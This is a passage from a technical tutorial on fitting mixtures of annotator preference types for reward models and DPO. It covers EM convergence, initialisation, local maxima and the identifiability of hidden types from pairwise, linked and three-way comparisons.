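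Here `gap_k(n)` is the reward gap $\Delta_k(n)$ between the chosen and the rejected response. The M-step can use small batches of comparisons shuffled in any order, as long as each comparison is weighted by its annotator's responsibility. The E-step must use all of an annotator's comparisons, because computing responsibilities from only those in a batch would discard most of the information about that annotator. With one comparison per annotator in the batch, this would amount to fitting the anonymous likelihood. If the types share part of a network, as when $K$ output layers sit on one language model, their rewards can't be updated separately, and the gradient steps must act on the sum over types.

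The same procedure works for DPO, with one policy $\pi_k$ per type. The gap becomes $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The E-step must also include the factor $\beta$, which Chidambaram and colleagues include in their derivation but not in their printed pseudocode. At their setting of $\beta=0.1$, omitting it in the E-step alone would make every gap there ten times too large. The E-step would then compute responsibilities under a different model from the one the M-step fits, and the ascent proof would no longer apply.

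Some common shortcuts break the ascent guarantee. Training on small batches uses noisy gradient estimates, so a training pass can lower $Q$, particularly with a large step size. Restarting each M-step from the pretrained model and stopping early can also lower $Q$, because the new networks may fit the weighted data less well than the ones they replace. A developer can detect either problem by computing $Q$ on the full data before and after each M-step, and can take smaller steps if it has dropped.

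A full E-step over a large dataset is slow, as *Online but Accurate Inference for Latent Variable Models with Local Gibbs Sampling* (2016) notes. Neal and Hinton proposed updating the responsibilities for one observation at a time, with an M-step after each update. In a mixture problem, their version converged about twice as fast as standard EM, according to *EM algorithm and variants*. The bound $F$ still never falls, but the likelihood can, as *Probabilistic Constraint Logic Programming* warns for partial E-steps in general. Out-of-date responsibilities make the KL term positive before the M-step, and it can then shrink by more than $F$ rises. A temporary dip in the log-likelihood therefore doesn't indicate a bug, although under exact EM it always does.

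Flexible networks can also fail to separate the types even when optimisation succeeds. The four annotators judged the same pairs, so their disagreement forced the types to differ. In many preference datasets each prompt appears only once, so no two annotators directly contradict each other. A network large enough to memorise its training data could then fit every annotator's choices under every type. All the products $f_k(i)$ would approach 1, the log-likelihood would approach its ceiling of zero, and the responsibilities would approach the mixing weights. The types can separate only if the networks learn patterns that generalise across prompts, which a penalty or a short training run encourages. A developer can also set aside some of each annotator's comparisons and compute responsibilities from those alone. The responsibilities then depend on how well each type predicts choices that its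 network was not trained on, but the ascent guarantee is lost because the two steps no longer use the same data.

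## Starting points, local optima and the number of types

EM never lowers the likelihood, but the solution it reaches depends on the starting point. In the four-annotator example, with answers 111, 110, 001 and 000, the best two-type fit has a log-likelihood of −5.55, but from some starting points EM gets stuck at −8.32, which is no better than the fit with a single reward.

### Types that never separate

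Suppose both types start with probability 0.5 on every pair. Every annotator's answers are then equally likely under either type, so all the responsibilities are 0.5. The M-step therefore fits both types to the same weighted votes, which leaves them identical and still at 0.5. If the two types start out identical with any other probabilities, one M-step sets both to the pooled fit, and they stay there.

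This problem can easily arise with reward models, because the natural way to initialise them is to copy a pretrained model $K$ times. The published EM-DPO algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues starts from $K$ copies of one language model with equal mixing weights. With an exact M-step, these copies would stay identical. In practice they can drift apart if each is trained on batches in a different order, but then the random order of the data determines the starting point.

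A better warm start gives every type the pooled reward plus a small random perturbation. In the example, if type 1 starts at 0.501 on the first two pairs and type 2 at 0.499, the reward gap doubles at every iteration and passes 1 after eight iterations. The first iteration raises the likelihood by only about 0.00005, so a stopping tolerance of 0.0001 would end the fit before the types had separated. Setting a minimum number of iterations prevents this. With three or more types, a small perturbation is less reliable because all the types move fastest along the same pattern of disagreement, and two of them can end up as near-copies on the same side of it.

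### Local maxima

Large initial differences can be worse than small ones. In the table, type 2 always starts with the complementary probabilities.

| Type 1's start on the three pairs | Type 1's final values | Final log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −8.32 |
| 0.501, 0.501, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | −5.55 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.8 | 1, 1, 0.5 | −5.55 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.89 | −8.32 |

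In the last row, the types differ sharply on the third pair, where an annotator's answer is unrelated to their other answers. That answer dominates the responsibilities, and the weaker evidence from the first two pairs shrinks at every iteration. When the types hardly differ on the first two pairs, EM converges to the wrong solution if type 1's probability on the third pair exceeds 0.854. This solution is a true local maximum, since no small change to the rewards or weights raises the likelihood. Its two types divide annotators only by their answer to the third pair, and it fits no better than a single reward.

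*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) proves that local maxima exist even with unlimited data from three or more equally common, well-separated Gaussian groups. In its construction, one fitted centre covers two groups while two centres share another, and the log-likelihood can be lower than at the true centres by any chosen amount. The equivalent in preference data would be one fitted type that combines two real types while two nearly identical fitted types split a third.

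The usual remedy for local optima is to run EM from several random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. The number of starts needed depends on the number of types. Suppose $K$ starting types land at random among $K$ equally common groups, and EM cannot move a type from one group to another. The probability that every group receives a type is $K!/K^K$, which is 22% for three types, 3.8% for five and 0.24% for eight. A 95% chance of at least one good start then requires 12, 77 and about 1,250 runs, respectively. This model is pessimistic because EM often does move types between groups that overlap, but it shows how quickly the required number of runs can grow. With language models, a developer can reduce the computation by running the restarts on linear rewards over frozen features and training full networks only from the best result.

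Annealing keeps the early responsibilities closer to equal. It raises each product $\alpha_k f_k(i)$ to a power $\tau$ below 1 before normalising, then increases $\tau$ to 1 during the fit. From the bad start in the table's last row, ten iterations with $\tau=0.6$ followed by ordinary EM reach −5.55. During annealing, the unsupported difference between the types on the third pair disappears, while their difference on the first two pairs remains because the annotators' answers to those pairs agree. With $\tau$ below 0.5, that difference would disappear too, and the types would merge. The right schedule depends on the data, and annealing can still end at a local maximum.

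### A type that takes everyone and a type with no one

In one example, type 1 starts at 0.5 on every pair and type 2 starts at 0.99, 0.01 and 0.5. An annotator of type 2 would probably give different answers to the first two pairs. None of the four does, so each annotator's answers have probability 0.005 under type 2, against 0.125 under type 1. All four therefore have responsibility 0.038 for type 2. The M-step sets the mixing weights to 0.962 and 0.038 and, because the responsibilities are equal across annotators, fits both types to the same votes. The result looks like a large majority and a small minority, but the two types have identical rewards, so any other weights would give the same likelihood.

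With neural rewards, one type can gradually absorb all the annotators. A network that happens to learn faster gains responsibility for most annotators, so it receives most of the training signal. Starting all the types near the pooled reward removes the initial advantage, and holding the mixing weights equal for a few iterations keeps it from building up. Dividing each type's loss by its total responsibility also helps, because a small type then takes gradient steps of normal size. None of these measures can create a second type if the annotators have the same preferences, so a developer should check whether the mixture predicts better than the pooled model.

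An empty type has a mixing weight of zero or nearly zero. Substituting the responsibilities into the update for the weights gives

$$\alpha_k^{t+1}=\alpha_k^{t}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{f_k(i)}{L_i},\qquad L_i=\sum_l\alpha_l^{t} f_l(i).$$

Each EM update multiplies a type's weight by the average, across annotators, of the type's likelihood divided by the current mixture's likelihood. A weight of zero therefore stays at zero, and a small positive weight grows only if this average exceeds 1. This happens when the type explains some annotators' choices so much better than the current mixture does that it outweighs the type's poor fit to the others.

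The ratio can also be used to choose where to put an empty type. At the bad local maximum in the table, every $L_i$ is 1/8. A new type with probabilities 1, 1 and 0.5 gives $f=1/2$ for two annotators and 0 for the other two, so its average ratio is $(4+4+0+0)/4=2$, and its weight would initially double at each iteration. At the best fit, every $L_i$ is 1/4 and no type can have a ratio above 1. Because the log-likelihood is concave in the mixing distribution, this proves that the fit is optimal for any number of types. The ratio test is harder to use with large reward models, because finding the reward with the highest ratio is an optimisation problem with its own local maxima.

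### What the convergence theorems cover

The standard analysis of EM is local. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, first consider unlimited data and a start within some radius of the true parameters $\theta^*$. Let $\lambda$ measure how sharply the M-step's objective peaks when the responsibilities are correct, and let $s$ measure how much an error in the parameters distorts that objective's gradient through the responsibilities. If $s<\lambda$ within the radius, then

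$$\|\theta^{t+1}-\theta^*\|\le\kappa\,\|\theta^{t}-\theta^*\|,\qquad \kappa=s/\lambda<1.$$

The error shrinks geometrically, but with finite data only down to a floor of $\varepsilon/(1-\kappa)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference within the radius between the updates computed from the sample and from unlimited data. Well-separated types make $\kappa$ small because a slightly wrong reward then hardly changes any annotator's responsibilities.

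For particular models, Balakrishnan and colleagues also derive how close the start must be to $\theta^*$ for their guarantee to hold. With two equally common Gaussian groups centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, the distance can be at most a quarter of the length of $\theta^*$. With two linear regressions whose coefficients are $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, it can be at most 1/32 of that length, and $\kappa$ is then at most 1/2. Both results need a signal-to-noise ratio above an unspecified constant. A start within 1/32, or about 3%, is already so accurate that EM would hardly be needed, but this radius is only what the proof can establish, and EM may well succeed from further away. For the regression case, *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* (2018) proves convergence without any special start when the two groups are equally common and the data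 are unlimited. It does not settle the cases of unequal groups or three or more components.

Much less is known about logistic regressions, the model that comparisons require. Fang and colleagues call Bradley-Terry mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) proves local geometric convergence for two logistic regressions if the signal is strong enough. The proof assumes that the two coefficient vectors are exact opposites, the features are Gaussian, and the probability of belonging to each group varies with the features. In preference terms, one type likes whatever the other dislikes, and the prompt and responses help to predict which type is choosing. Each observation also draws its own type. The general theorem of Balakrishnan and colleagues could cover annotators who each make many comparisons, but someone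 would first have to verify its conditions for that likelihood. For neural rewards, whether EM converges to the true types is still an empirical question.

### Starts from clustering and from moments

Since the theorems assume a good starting point, several methods use a different algorithm to find one. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) does this for rankings. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by picking the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. The method turns each ranking into a vector of pairwise outcomes and groups the vectors by spectral clustering, which first reduces them to the few directions in which they vary most. It then fits a model to each group and starts EM from the results. The clustering step is accurate when the differences between types are large relative to the noise, and it doesn't depend on the Plackett-Luce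 form.

Full rankings suit this method because every person's vector covers the same pairs. In much language-model data, two annotators never see the same prompt, so their votes don't form comparable vectors. A developer can instead subtract the rejected response's feature vector from the chosen one's, average these differences for each annotator, and cluster the averages. If each person made only a few comparisons, the averages may differ more because of the prompts than because of the annotators' tastes.

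Tensor methods work from the rates at which the same annotators agree on several pairs. If $p_{ka}$ is the probability that type $k$ chooses the first response in pair $a$, a random annotator chooses the first response in pairs $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probability

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,p_{ka}\,p_{kb}\,p_{kc}.$$

These probabilities form a three-dimensional array, and the method recovers the types by decomposing it into $K$ products of this form, which is possible when the types' probability vectors are linearly independent. The method needs no starting guess, but each annotator must make at least three comparisons, and many annotators must judge the same three pairs. Because even 20 pairs give 1,140 possible sets of three, the method suits a fixed panel of prompts better than ordinary chat logs. *Breaking the gridlock in Mixture-of-Experts* (2018) combines the two approaches for a related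 model. As Fruytier and colleagues describe it, a tensor decomposition recovers the separate regressions, and EM then fits only the function that assigns inputs to them.

### How many types to fit

Adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood on the training data, so the choice of $K$ needs another criterion. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is $-2\ell+p\log n$ for a model with $p$ free parameters and $n$ observations, and lower values are better. In the four-annotator example, one type has three parameters and two types have seven. If $n$ is the number of annotators, the two models tie exactly at 20.8. If $n$ is the number of comparisons, one type has the lower BIC, 24.1 against 28.5. Counting annotators is easier to justify, since they are the independent units in the likelihood. With 40 annotators who answer in the same proportions, two types have the lower BIC under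 either definition of $n$. BIC works reasonably well for linear rewards with a few dozen features. It is of little use for neural networks, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a trained network has adapted to the data.

Held-out prediction works for any reward model. A developer can hold out some comparisons from known annotators, which tests whether the types help predict a person's next choice. The model computes responsibilities from that person's other comparisons and uses them to weight the types' predictions. A developer can also hold out whole annotators, which tests whether the rewards and mixing weights carry over to new people. The score for each new annotator must be the joint probability of all their choices. In the earlier 70/30 population, scoring two choices separately gives a loss of 1.24 per annotator under both the single reward and the true mixture.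 Scoring them jointly lowers the mixture's loss to 1.13 and leaves the single reward's at 1.24.

Held-out likelihood is more useful for choosing a model that predicts well than for finding the true number of types. Li and colleagues simulated comparisons from eight types and used five-fold cross-validation to choose among 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the algorithm described below. Cross-validation chose more than eight in 47 of 50 runs with three features and in 46 of 50 with 50 features. Extra components do little harm to prediction because several of them can represent the same real type. A developer who wants to interpret the types should therefore prefer the smallest $K$ whose held-out likelihood is close to the best.

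The developer can also check stability by fitting the model from several starting points, matching the types between fits (their numbering is arbitrary), and counting how many annotators keep the same most likely type. If many annotators change type between fits with nearly equal likelihoods, the data don't support that division. Agreement between fits is weaker evidence that the division is right, because every run may reach the same bad maximum. For example, if every run starts with identical types, the types stay identical and the fits agree perfectly.

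With too few types, at least one fitted reward has to pool people who disagree, so that part of the population has the same problems as under a single reward. Too many types split real groups, so the mixing weights no longer measure how common a preference is, and the smallest types are prone to extreme reward gaps. Fitting also becomes slower. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) cites a proof that, when several components fit data from a single Gaussian, a gradient version of EM converges from a random start at a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of iterations. Halving a bound of this form takes four times as many iterations, whereas under geometric convergence each halving takes the same number of additional iterations.

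### Many weighted points instead of a few types

Li and colleagues avoid choosing a small number of types in advance. Their reward is linear in features from a pretrained model, and each comparison draws its own vector of reward weights $\beta$ from an unknown distribution $G$. If $x$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, the probability of choosing the first is

$$p_G(x)=\int\sigma(x^\top\beta)\,dG(\beta).$$

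A mixture of $K$ types is the case in which $G$ consists of $K$ points. The log-likelihood has local maxima as a function of the points' positions, but it is concave in $G$ as a whole. For $N$ comparisons, some best $G$ within a bounded region has at most $N+1$ points. The algorithm therefore uses many points, called particles, and adjusts both their positions and their weights:

1. Draw $J$ positions at random from a ball of radius $r$. With the positions fixed, find the weights that maximise the likelihood, which is a concave problem.
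2. With the weights fixed, move every particle by $H$ gradient steps.
3. Find the best weights again and return to step 2.

Each gradient step is

$$\beta_j\leftarrow\Pi_r\Big(\beta_j+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n\,\sigma'(x_n^\top\beta_j)\,x_n\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_r$ moves any particle that leaves the ball to the nearest point inside it, which keeps the reward gaps finite. The factor $e_n$ is $1/p_G(x_n)$ if the annotator chose the first response and $-1/(1-p_G(x_n))$ otherwise, so choices with low predicted probability move the particles more. The ordinary gradient would also multiply each particle's step by its weight. Li and colleagues omit that factor, so a particle with zero weight keeps moving and can regain weight at the next reweighting, unlike an empty type in EM.

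They prove two kinds of global convergence. For any fixed dataset, with a small enough step size and enough particles, the log-likelihood approaches the best value within the ball at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ rounds of steps 2 and 3. This holds with any chosen probability below 1 over the random starting positions, and requires no assumptions about the true distribution. The required number of particles is finite but depends on the data, and the theorem doesn't include a formula for it.

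The faster rate requires a finite number of true types. Each type must have at least a minimum share and lie a minimum distance from the others. No two types may have nearly opposite reward weights, and none may be close to indifferent. The feature differences must be bounded, with a density that stays above some positive level around zero. With unlimited data the likelihood gap is then at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{(1+\eta Ht)^2}+e^{-ct}\right),$$

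where $C$ and $c$ are constants that don't depend on the number of particles. Finite data add a statistical error that further iterations can't remove. Li and colleagues also show that the $1/t^2$ rate can't be improved in general. Close to the solution it is slower than EM's geometric rate, but it holds from a random start.

Their simulations compare the particle algorithm with EM on 18,000 training comparisons with three features, repeated 50 times for each of six true numbers of types between 2 and 20. The particle algorithm used 64 particles and at most 10,000 position updates. They ran EM from five random starts, for up to 25,000 iterations each, and kept the run with the highest training likelihood. One version of EM was given the true number of types, and another always fitted six.

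On 2,000 test comparisons, the particle algorithm estimated the choice probabilities about as accurately as EM given the true number of types. EM was slightly better when there were few types, and the particle algorithm was slightly better when there were many. EM fixed at six types did about as well as EM given the true number when that number was six or fewer, but its error grew steadily as the true number rose above six. The running time of EM given the true number rose steeply with the number of types, while the particle algorithm's stayed fairly stable. Part of this difference arises because EM's time includes all five starts. In a separate test, reweighting after every 1,000 position updates instead of after each one cut the average running time from 71.3 to 12.2 minutes and changed the error by less than 1%.

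These experiments measure how well the algorithm predicts choices, which is easier than recovering the types. The algorithm outputs up to 64 weighted points, and a developer who wants types must still decide which points belong to the same type. The proof for a fixed dataset assumes that a particle starts near each point of the best solution. In a ball of radius 3, a random particle lands within distance 1 of a given point with probability at most $3^{-d}$ for $d$ features. This bound is 1 in 27 for three features but less than 1 in $10^{23}$ for 50, so the theorem probably explains little of the algorithm's good results with 64 particles in high dimensions.

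The paper's likelihood also doesn't use annotator identities. A developer who has them could replace each comparison's probability with the joint probability of an annotator's choices. The log-likelihood would still be concave in $G$ and the reweighting step would work as before, but the convergence proofs don't cover that version.

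## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about hidden types

Two different mixtures can predict exactly the same choices. More data of the same kind will never separate them, so even an algorithm that always finds the highest likelihood can return the wrong types. A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one candidate, apart from some harmless ambiguities. Two published results on preference mixtures reach different conclusions, both correct, because they assume different data and different kinds of reward. One shows that the types can't be recovered from comparisons, and the other that they almost always can.

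### Two harmless ambiguities

The numbering of the types is arbitrary. There are six ways to label three types 1, 2 and 3, and all six give the same likelihood.

The other ambiguity is the additive constant from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A mixture has one for each combination of type and prompt. Fang and colleagues list the usual remedies, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one chosen item's score to zero. Neither choice affects which policy is best for a given type. But because the constants are arbitrary, reward levels can't be compared between types. If a response has reward 3 under type 1 and reward 1 under type 2, type 1 doesn't necessarily like it more. A method that tries to serve the worst-off type therefore needs a baseline for each type, which comparisons don't supply.

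### Opposed types that look indifferent

Suppose half the annotators have reward function $r$ and the other half have exactly the opposite one, $-r$. If the first half has reward gap $\Delta$ on some pair, the pooled rate for that pair is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\Delta)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-\Delta)=1-\sigma(\Delta)$. The same happens on every pair. Chidambaram and colleagues state this as a lemma for linear rewards. If half the annotators choose the shorter answer 80% of the time and the other half choose the longer one 80% of the time, anonymous comparisons look the same as if nobody cared about length. The strength of the preferences makes no difference, and neither does the number of opposed pairs of types.

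Unequal shares don't remove the problem. If a share $\alpha>\tfrac12$ of annotators has reward $r$ and the rest have $-r$, then

$$\alpha\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta)=(2\alpha-1)\,\sigma(\Delta)+2(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12.$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which a share $2\alpha-1$ has reward $r$ and everyone else chooses at random. With $\alpha=0.7$, a population in which 70% have reward $r$ and 30% have the opposite reward gives the same anonymous data as one in which 40% have reward $r$ and 60% choose at random. If annotators with reward $r$ choose response A with probability 0.9, A's pooled rate is 0.66 in both populations. Intermediate populations fit too, so the data only narrow the share with reward $r$ to between 40% and 70%.

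### Two types and five responses

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient to identify hidden preferences when each annotator supplies little data. Yet Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that anonymous comparisons generically identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types over at least five items. "Generically" means for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, as a line has zero area in a plane.

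The setting is a fixed set of $n$ items, such as $n$ responses to one prompt, with no features linking them. Unlimited data would determine the pooled preference rate for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each rate gives one equation. Each type has $n-1$ free reward gaps. A mixture of two types also has one free mixing weight, so it has $2(n-1)+1 = 2n-1$ unknowns. A mixture of three types has two free weights and $3n-1$ unknowns in total.

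| Responses | Equations | Unknowns, two types | Unknowns, three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With four responses there are fewer equations than unknowns, and almost every two-type mixture belongs to a continuous family of mixtures that all predict the same six rates. With five responses there is one equation more than there are unknowns. In general, $2K+1$ is the smallest number of responses that gives at least as many equations as unknowns for $K$ types.

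Having at least as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. The equation $x^2=4$ has one unknown and two solutions, and equations can also be redundant. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and any number of responses. In one version, type 1 prefers responses 1 and 2 to all the others. In the other, type 1 likes response 1 and dislikes response 2. Type 2 has the opposite preferences to type 1 in both versions, so every pair has a rate of 0.5. With 100 responses, there are 4,950 equations for 199 unknowns, and both versions satisfy all of them.

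Zhang and colleagues therefore had to count solutions directly. They multiplied out the denominators to turn the equations into polynomials. They then used computer algebra to check one mixture of five items, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and found exactly two solutions, which are the same mixture with the type labels swapped. They used algebraic geometry to prove that the same count holds for all mixtures outside a set of measure zero. Each further item adds equations that reduce to a linear system for its two scores, so the result carries over to six or more items. They did not prove a result for three or more types.

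The lemma and the theorem are compatible because the mixtures that the lemma shows to be unidentifiable from comparisons lie in the theorem's set of measure zero. A small change to either type's rewards makes the types no longer exactly opposite. This is less reassuring for a population whose members hold opposing views, as people do on some matters, because two nearly opposite types produce rates so close to 0.5 that a realistic dataset may not distinguish them from indifference. The theorem also requires the rates for all ten pairs among five responses to one prompt, but many preference datasets contain a single pair per prompt.

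### What anonymous comparisons fix when rewards are linear

Features can link different prompts. In the linear model of the previous section, the probability $p(x)$ of choosing the first response is the average of $\sigma(x^\top\beta)$ over annotators, where $x$ is the feature difference between the two responses and $\beta$ is an annotator's vector of reward weights, or preference vector. Let $g$ be the density of $\beta$.

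Write the logistic function as $\sigma(t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(t/2)$. The function $\tanh$ is odd, so it takes opposite values at $\beta$ and $-\beta$. Now split the density into two parts:

$$g(\beta)=\tfrac12\big[g(\beta)+g(-\beta)\big]+\tfrac12\big[g(\beta)-g(-\beta)\big].$$

The first part gives equal weight to opposite vectors, so its contributions cancel. What remains is

$$p(x)=\frac12+\frac14\int\tanh\!\Big(\frac{x^\top\beta}{2}\Big)\,\big[g(\beta)-g(-\beta)\big]\,d\beta.$$

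Anonymous comparisons therefore depend only on the difference between the density at a preference vector and the density at its opposite. Li and colleagues prove that, conversely, unlimited comparisons determine this difference if preference vectors have bounded length and the observed feature differences fill some region around zero. The power series of $\tanh$ contains every odd power and no even ones, so knowing $p(x)$ near zero gives the average of every odd power of $x^\top\beta$. These averages determine the difference.

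The average preference vector is one of these odd moments, and it equals four times the slope of $p$ at $x=0$. Estimating that slope requires comparisons between nearly identical responses. With a fixed set of responses and no limit on the types, anonymous data generally can't determine the average reward, which matters when one model has to serve several groups.

Suppose there are finitely many types, none is indifferent, and no two have exactly opposite vectors. Type $k$ has weight $\alpha_k$ at $\beta_k$, and no annotator has the vector $-\beta_k$, so the probability at $\beta_k$ minus the probability at $-\beta_k$ is $\alpha_k$. Any distribution with the same differences must therefore put at least $\alpha_k$ at each $\beta_k$. Since these weights add up to one, it must be the same distribution.

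This agrees with the identifiability result of Li and colleagues, which has the same conditions. Their result rules out continuous as well as finite alternative mixtures, and it allows more types than features. They report that a 2021 result by Auder and colleagues required linearly independent preference vectors. Identifiability is a problem only for types with exactly opposite vectors, $\beta$ and $-\beta$. Types with vectors $\beta$ and $-2\beta$ are identifiable, although the evidence then comes entirely from the shape of the logistic curve.

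An example with two features, accuracy and brevity, shows where the information about hidden types comes from. The two types are equally common, and both give accuracy a weight of 2. Type 1 gives brevity a weight of 1, and type 2 gives it −1.

| The first response is | Rate of choosing it |
|---|---|
| equally accurate and briefer | 0.500 |
| more accurate and equally long | 0.881 |
| more accurate and briefer | 0.842 |
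| more accurate and longer | 0.842 |

When two responses are equally accurate, annotators seem indifferent to length. When one is more accurate, a difference in length in either direction makes annotators choose it less often. No single linear reward can produce this pattern, because if being shorter made the accurate response more likely to be chosen, being longer would make it less likely. The pattern arises because both types prefer accuracy, which moves them away from the centre of the logistic curve, where their opposite preferences about length would cancel. If a developer filtered the data so that all responses were equally accurate, the accuracy weights would never affect a choice and the two types would look exactly opposed.

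Continuous distributions are harder to recover. Wherever the density is positive at both $\beta$ and $-\beta$, an amount equal to the smaller of the two densities can be moved from both points to any other pair of opposite vectors without changing the data. With a single feature, 32% of a normal distribution is movable in this way if its mean is one standard deviation from zero. Those annotators could all be indifferent, or they could be two camps with extreme and opposite views. The movable part shrinks to 4.6% if the mean is two standard deviations from zero. If the mean is zero, the whole population is movable, and any amount of disagreement produces the same data as indifference.

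We can avoid this problem by assuming that everyone gives a positive weight to the same feature, such as accuracy, so that no two people have opposite preference vectors. The earlier argument then works for continuous distributions too. Li and colleagues note that econometricians impose a similar restriction in a related model of binary choice. The assumption is plausible for accuracy but much less so for tone or political content.

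### What annotator identities add

Linking each annotator's choices reveals opposed types. If each type makes its preferred choice with probability 0.8, an annotator who judges the same pair twice repeats their choice with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, while an indifferent annotator repeats it with probability 0.5. People may remember their first answer, so a better test is to use a second pair on which the types disagree just as strongly.

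In the linear model, write $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the values of $\tanh(x^\top\beta/2)$ on an annotator's two comparisons. The probability of choosing the first response both times is the average of

$$\tfrac14\,(1+t_1)(1+t_2)=\tfrac14\,(1+t_1+t_2+t_1t_2).$$

Reversing $\beta$ changes the signs of $t_1$ and $t_2$ but not their product. The product therefore depends on the symmetric part of the distribution, which can't be recovered from single choices. Expanding the product in powers gives all the even moments, and single choices already give the odd ones. So two linked comparisons per annotator are enough to identify any distribution of bounded preference vectors, if the reward is linear, the features vary freely, and an annotator's two answers are independent given their preferences.

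Without a reward function that links different pairs, two answers are not enough. Here are two populations that judge pairs of the same kind:

| | Half choose A with probability 0.7, half with 0.3 | 20% choose A with probability 0.9, 80% with 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A in one comparison | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A in both of two | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| A in all of three | 0.185 | 0.197 |

Only the third answer distinguishes the population with two equal camps from the one with a small group of enthusiasts. Using many different pairs doesn't help by itself. Two answers per annotator give a matrix of joint rates, $\sum_k\alpha_k\,p_{ka}\,p_{kb}$, where $p_{ka}$ is type $k$'s probability of choosing the first response in pair $a$. A matrix can usually be written as a sum of $K$ such products in infinitely many ways. With three answers, the tensor methods of the previous section can recover the types from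 the array of joint rates.

General mixtures therefore usually require three independent answers per annotator. According to Zhang and colleagues, Oh and Shah's 2014 method draws several comparisons from the same type for each observation and would fail without them even with infinite data. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) study rankings of many items, each of which looks like a single answer but contains many linked comparisons. They divide the items into three groups so that each ranking supplies three pieces of evidence about the same person. A developer with many comparisons per annotator can likewise split each person's comparisons into three batches and treat each batch as one answer with many possible outcomes, which makes it easier to separate a large number of types.

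A developer could also estimate each annotator's preferences separately. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works in the linear model if the person's comparisons cover every direction in the feature space, although their lemma assumes exact choice probabilities, which a single answer to each question doesn't provide. They object that the number of comparisons must grow with the number of reward parameters. That is correct for individual estimates, but the objection doesn't apply to a mixture model, in which annotators of the same type contribute to the same reward function. The argument for "the necessity of ternary preferences" in their paper's title is strongest when each annotator answers only once, and much weaker when the dataset records who made each choice.

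### What a third response adds

In a three-way choice, an annotator picks the best of three responses. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives response $j$ the probability $e^{r_j}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3})$. Suppose that two equally common, opposed types assign the following scores:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, scores 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
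| Type 2, scores −2, 0, 0 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Average share | 0.425 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Everyone indifferent | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

If annotators compared the responses in pairs, each response would win half the time. With three responses, the supporters of response 1 raise its share from a third to 0.787, but its opponents can lower it by at most a third, so the two groups' effects no longer cancel. A response with score $t$ beats two others with score 0 with probability $\sigma(t-\log 2)$. The third response therefore moves the logistic curve's centre of symmetry away from $t=0$, much as the shared taste for accuracy did.

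These three shares don't prove that there are two types, because a single type with a reward gap of 0.39 in favour of response 1 would produce them too. But that single type would choose response 1 in 60% of pairs, while the two types together would choose it in 50%. Other three-way choices can also distinguish the explanations. If the feature differences double, the two types give response 1 a share of 0.487, while the single type gives it 0.522. Identifying the types therefore requires a range of choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that three-way choices alone generically identify two types over at least four items, one fewer than comparisons require.

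For linear rewards there is a much broader theorem, which Fox and colleagues published in 2012 and Chidambaram and colleagues restate. It says that choices among at least three options identify the whole density of preference vectors, with no limit on the number of types and no assumption about the density's shape, under these conditions:

- The moments $m_l$, the averages of $\|\beta\|^l$, are finite and satisfy $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$, which is called the Carleman condition.
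- The feature vectors of the options can take any value in an open set around zero.
- Preferences are independent of the features.

Given infinitely many annotators, one choice from each is enough under certain conditions. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that these conditions have natural interpretations for language models, but they don't test them on real preference data, and some are easier to accept than others.

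The Carleman condition limits how fast the moments can grow. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it, and so does any distribution with bounded preferences. A log-normal distribution doesn't, but nothing suggests that annotators' preferences have such long tails.

The condition on features is more demanding. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret it as requiring the dataset to vary enough along dimensions such as helpfulness and coherence to separate annotators' tastes. A language model's features may have thousands of dimensions, and real responses probably occupy only a small part of that space. Longer answers tend to contain more detail. If length and detail always rose together by the same amount, an annotator who valued only length would make the same choices as one who valued only detail. The theorem also assumes the features are given, while a reward model usually learns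 its features from the same comparisons.

The independence condition extends the E-step's assumption about prompts to responses, so it is just as doubtful when users write their own prompts. It fails if an assistant has already adapted its responses to the user.

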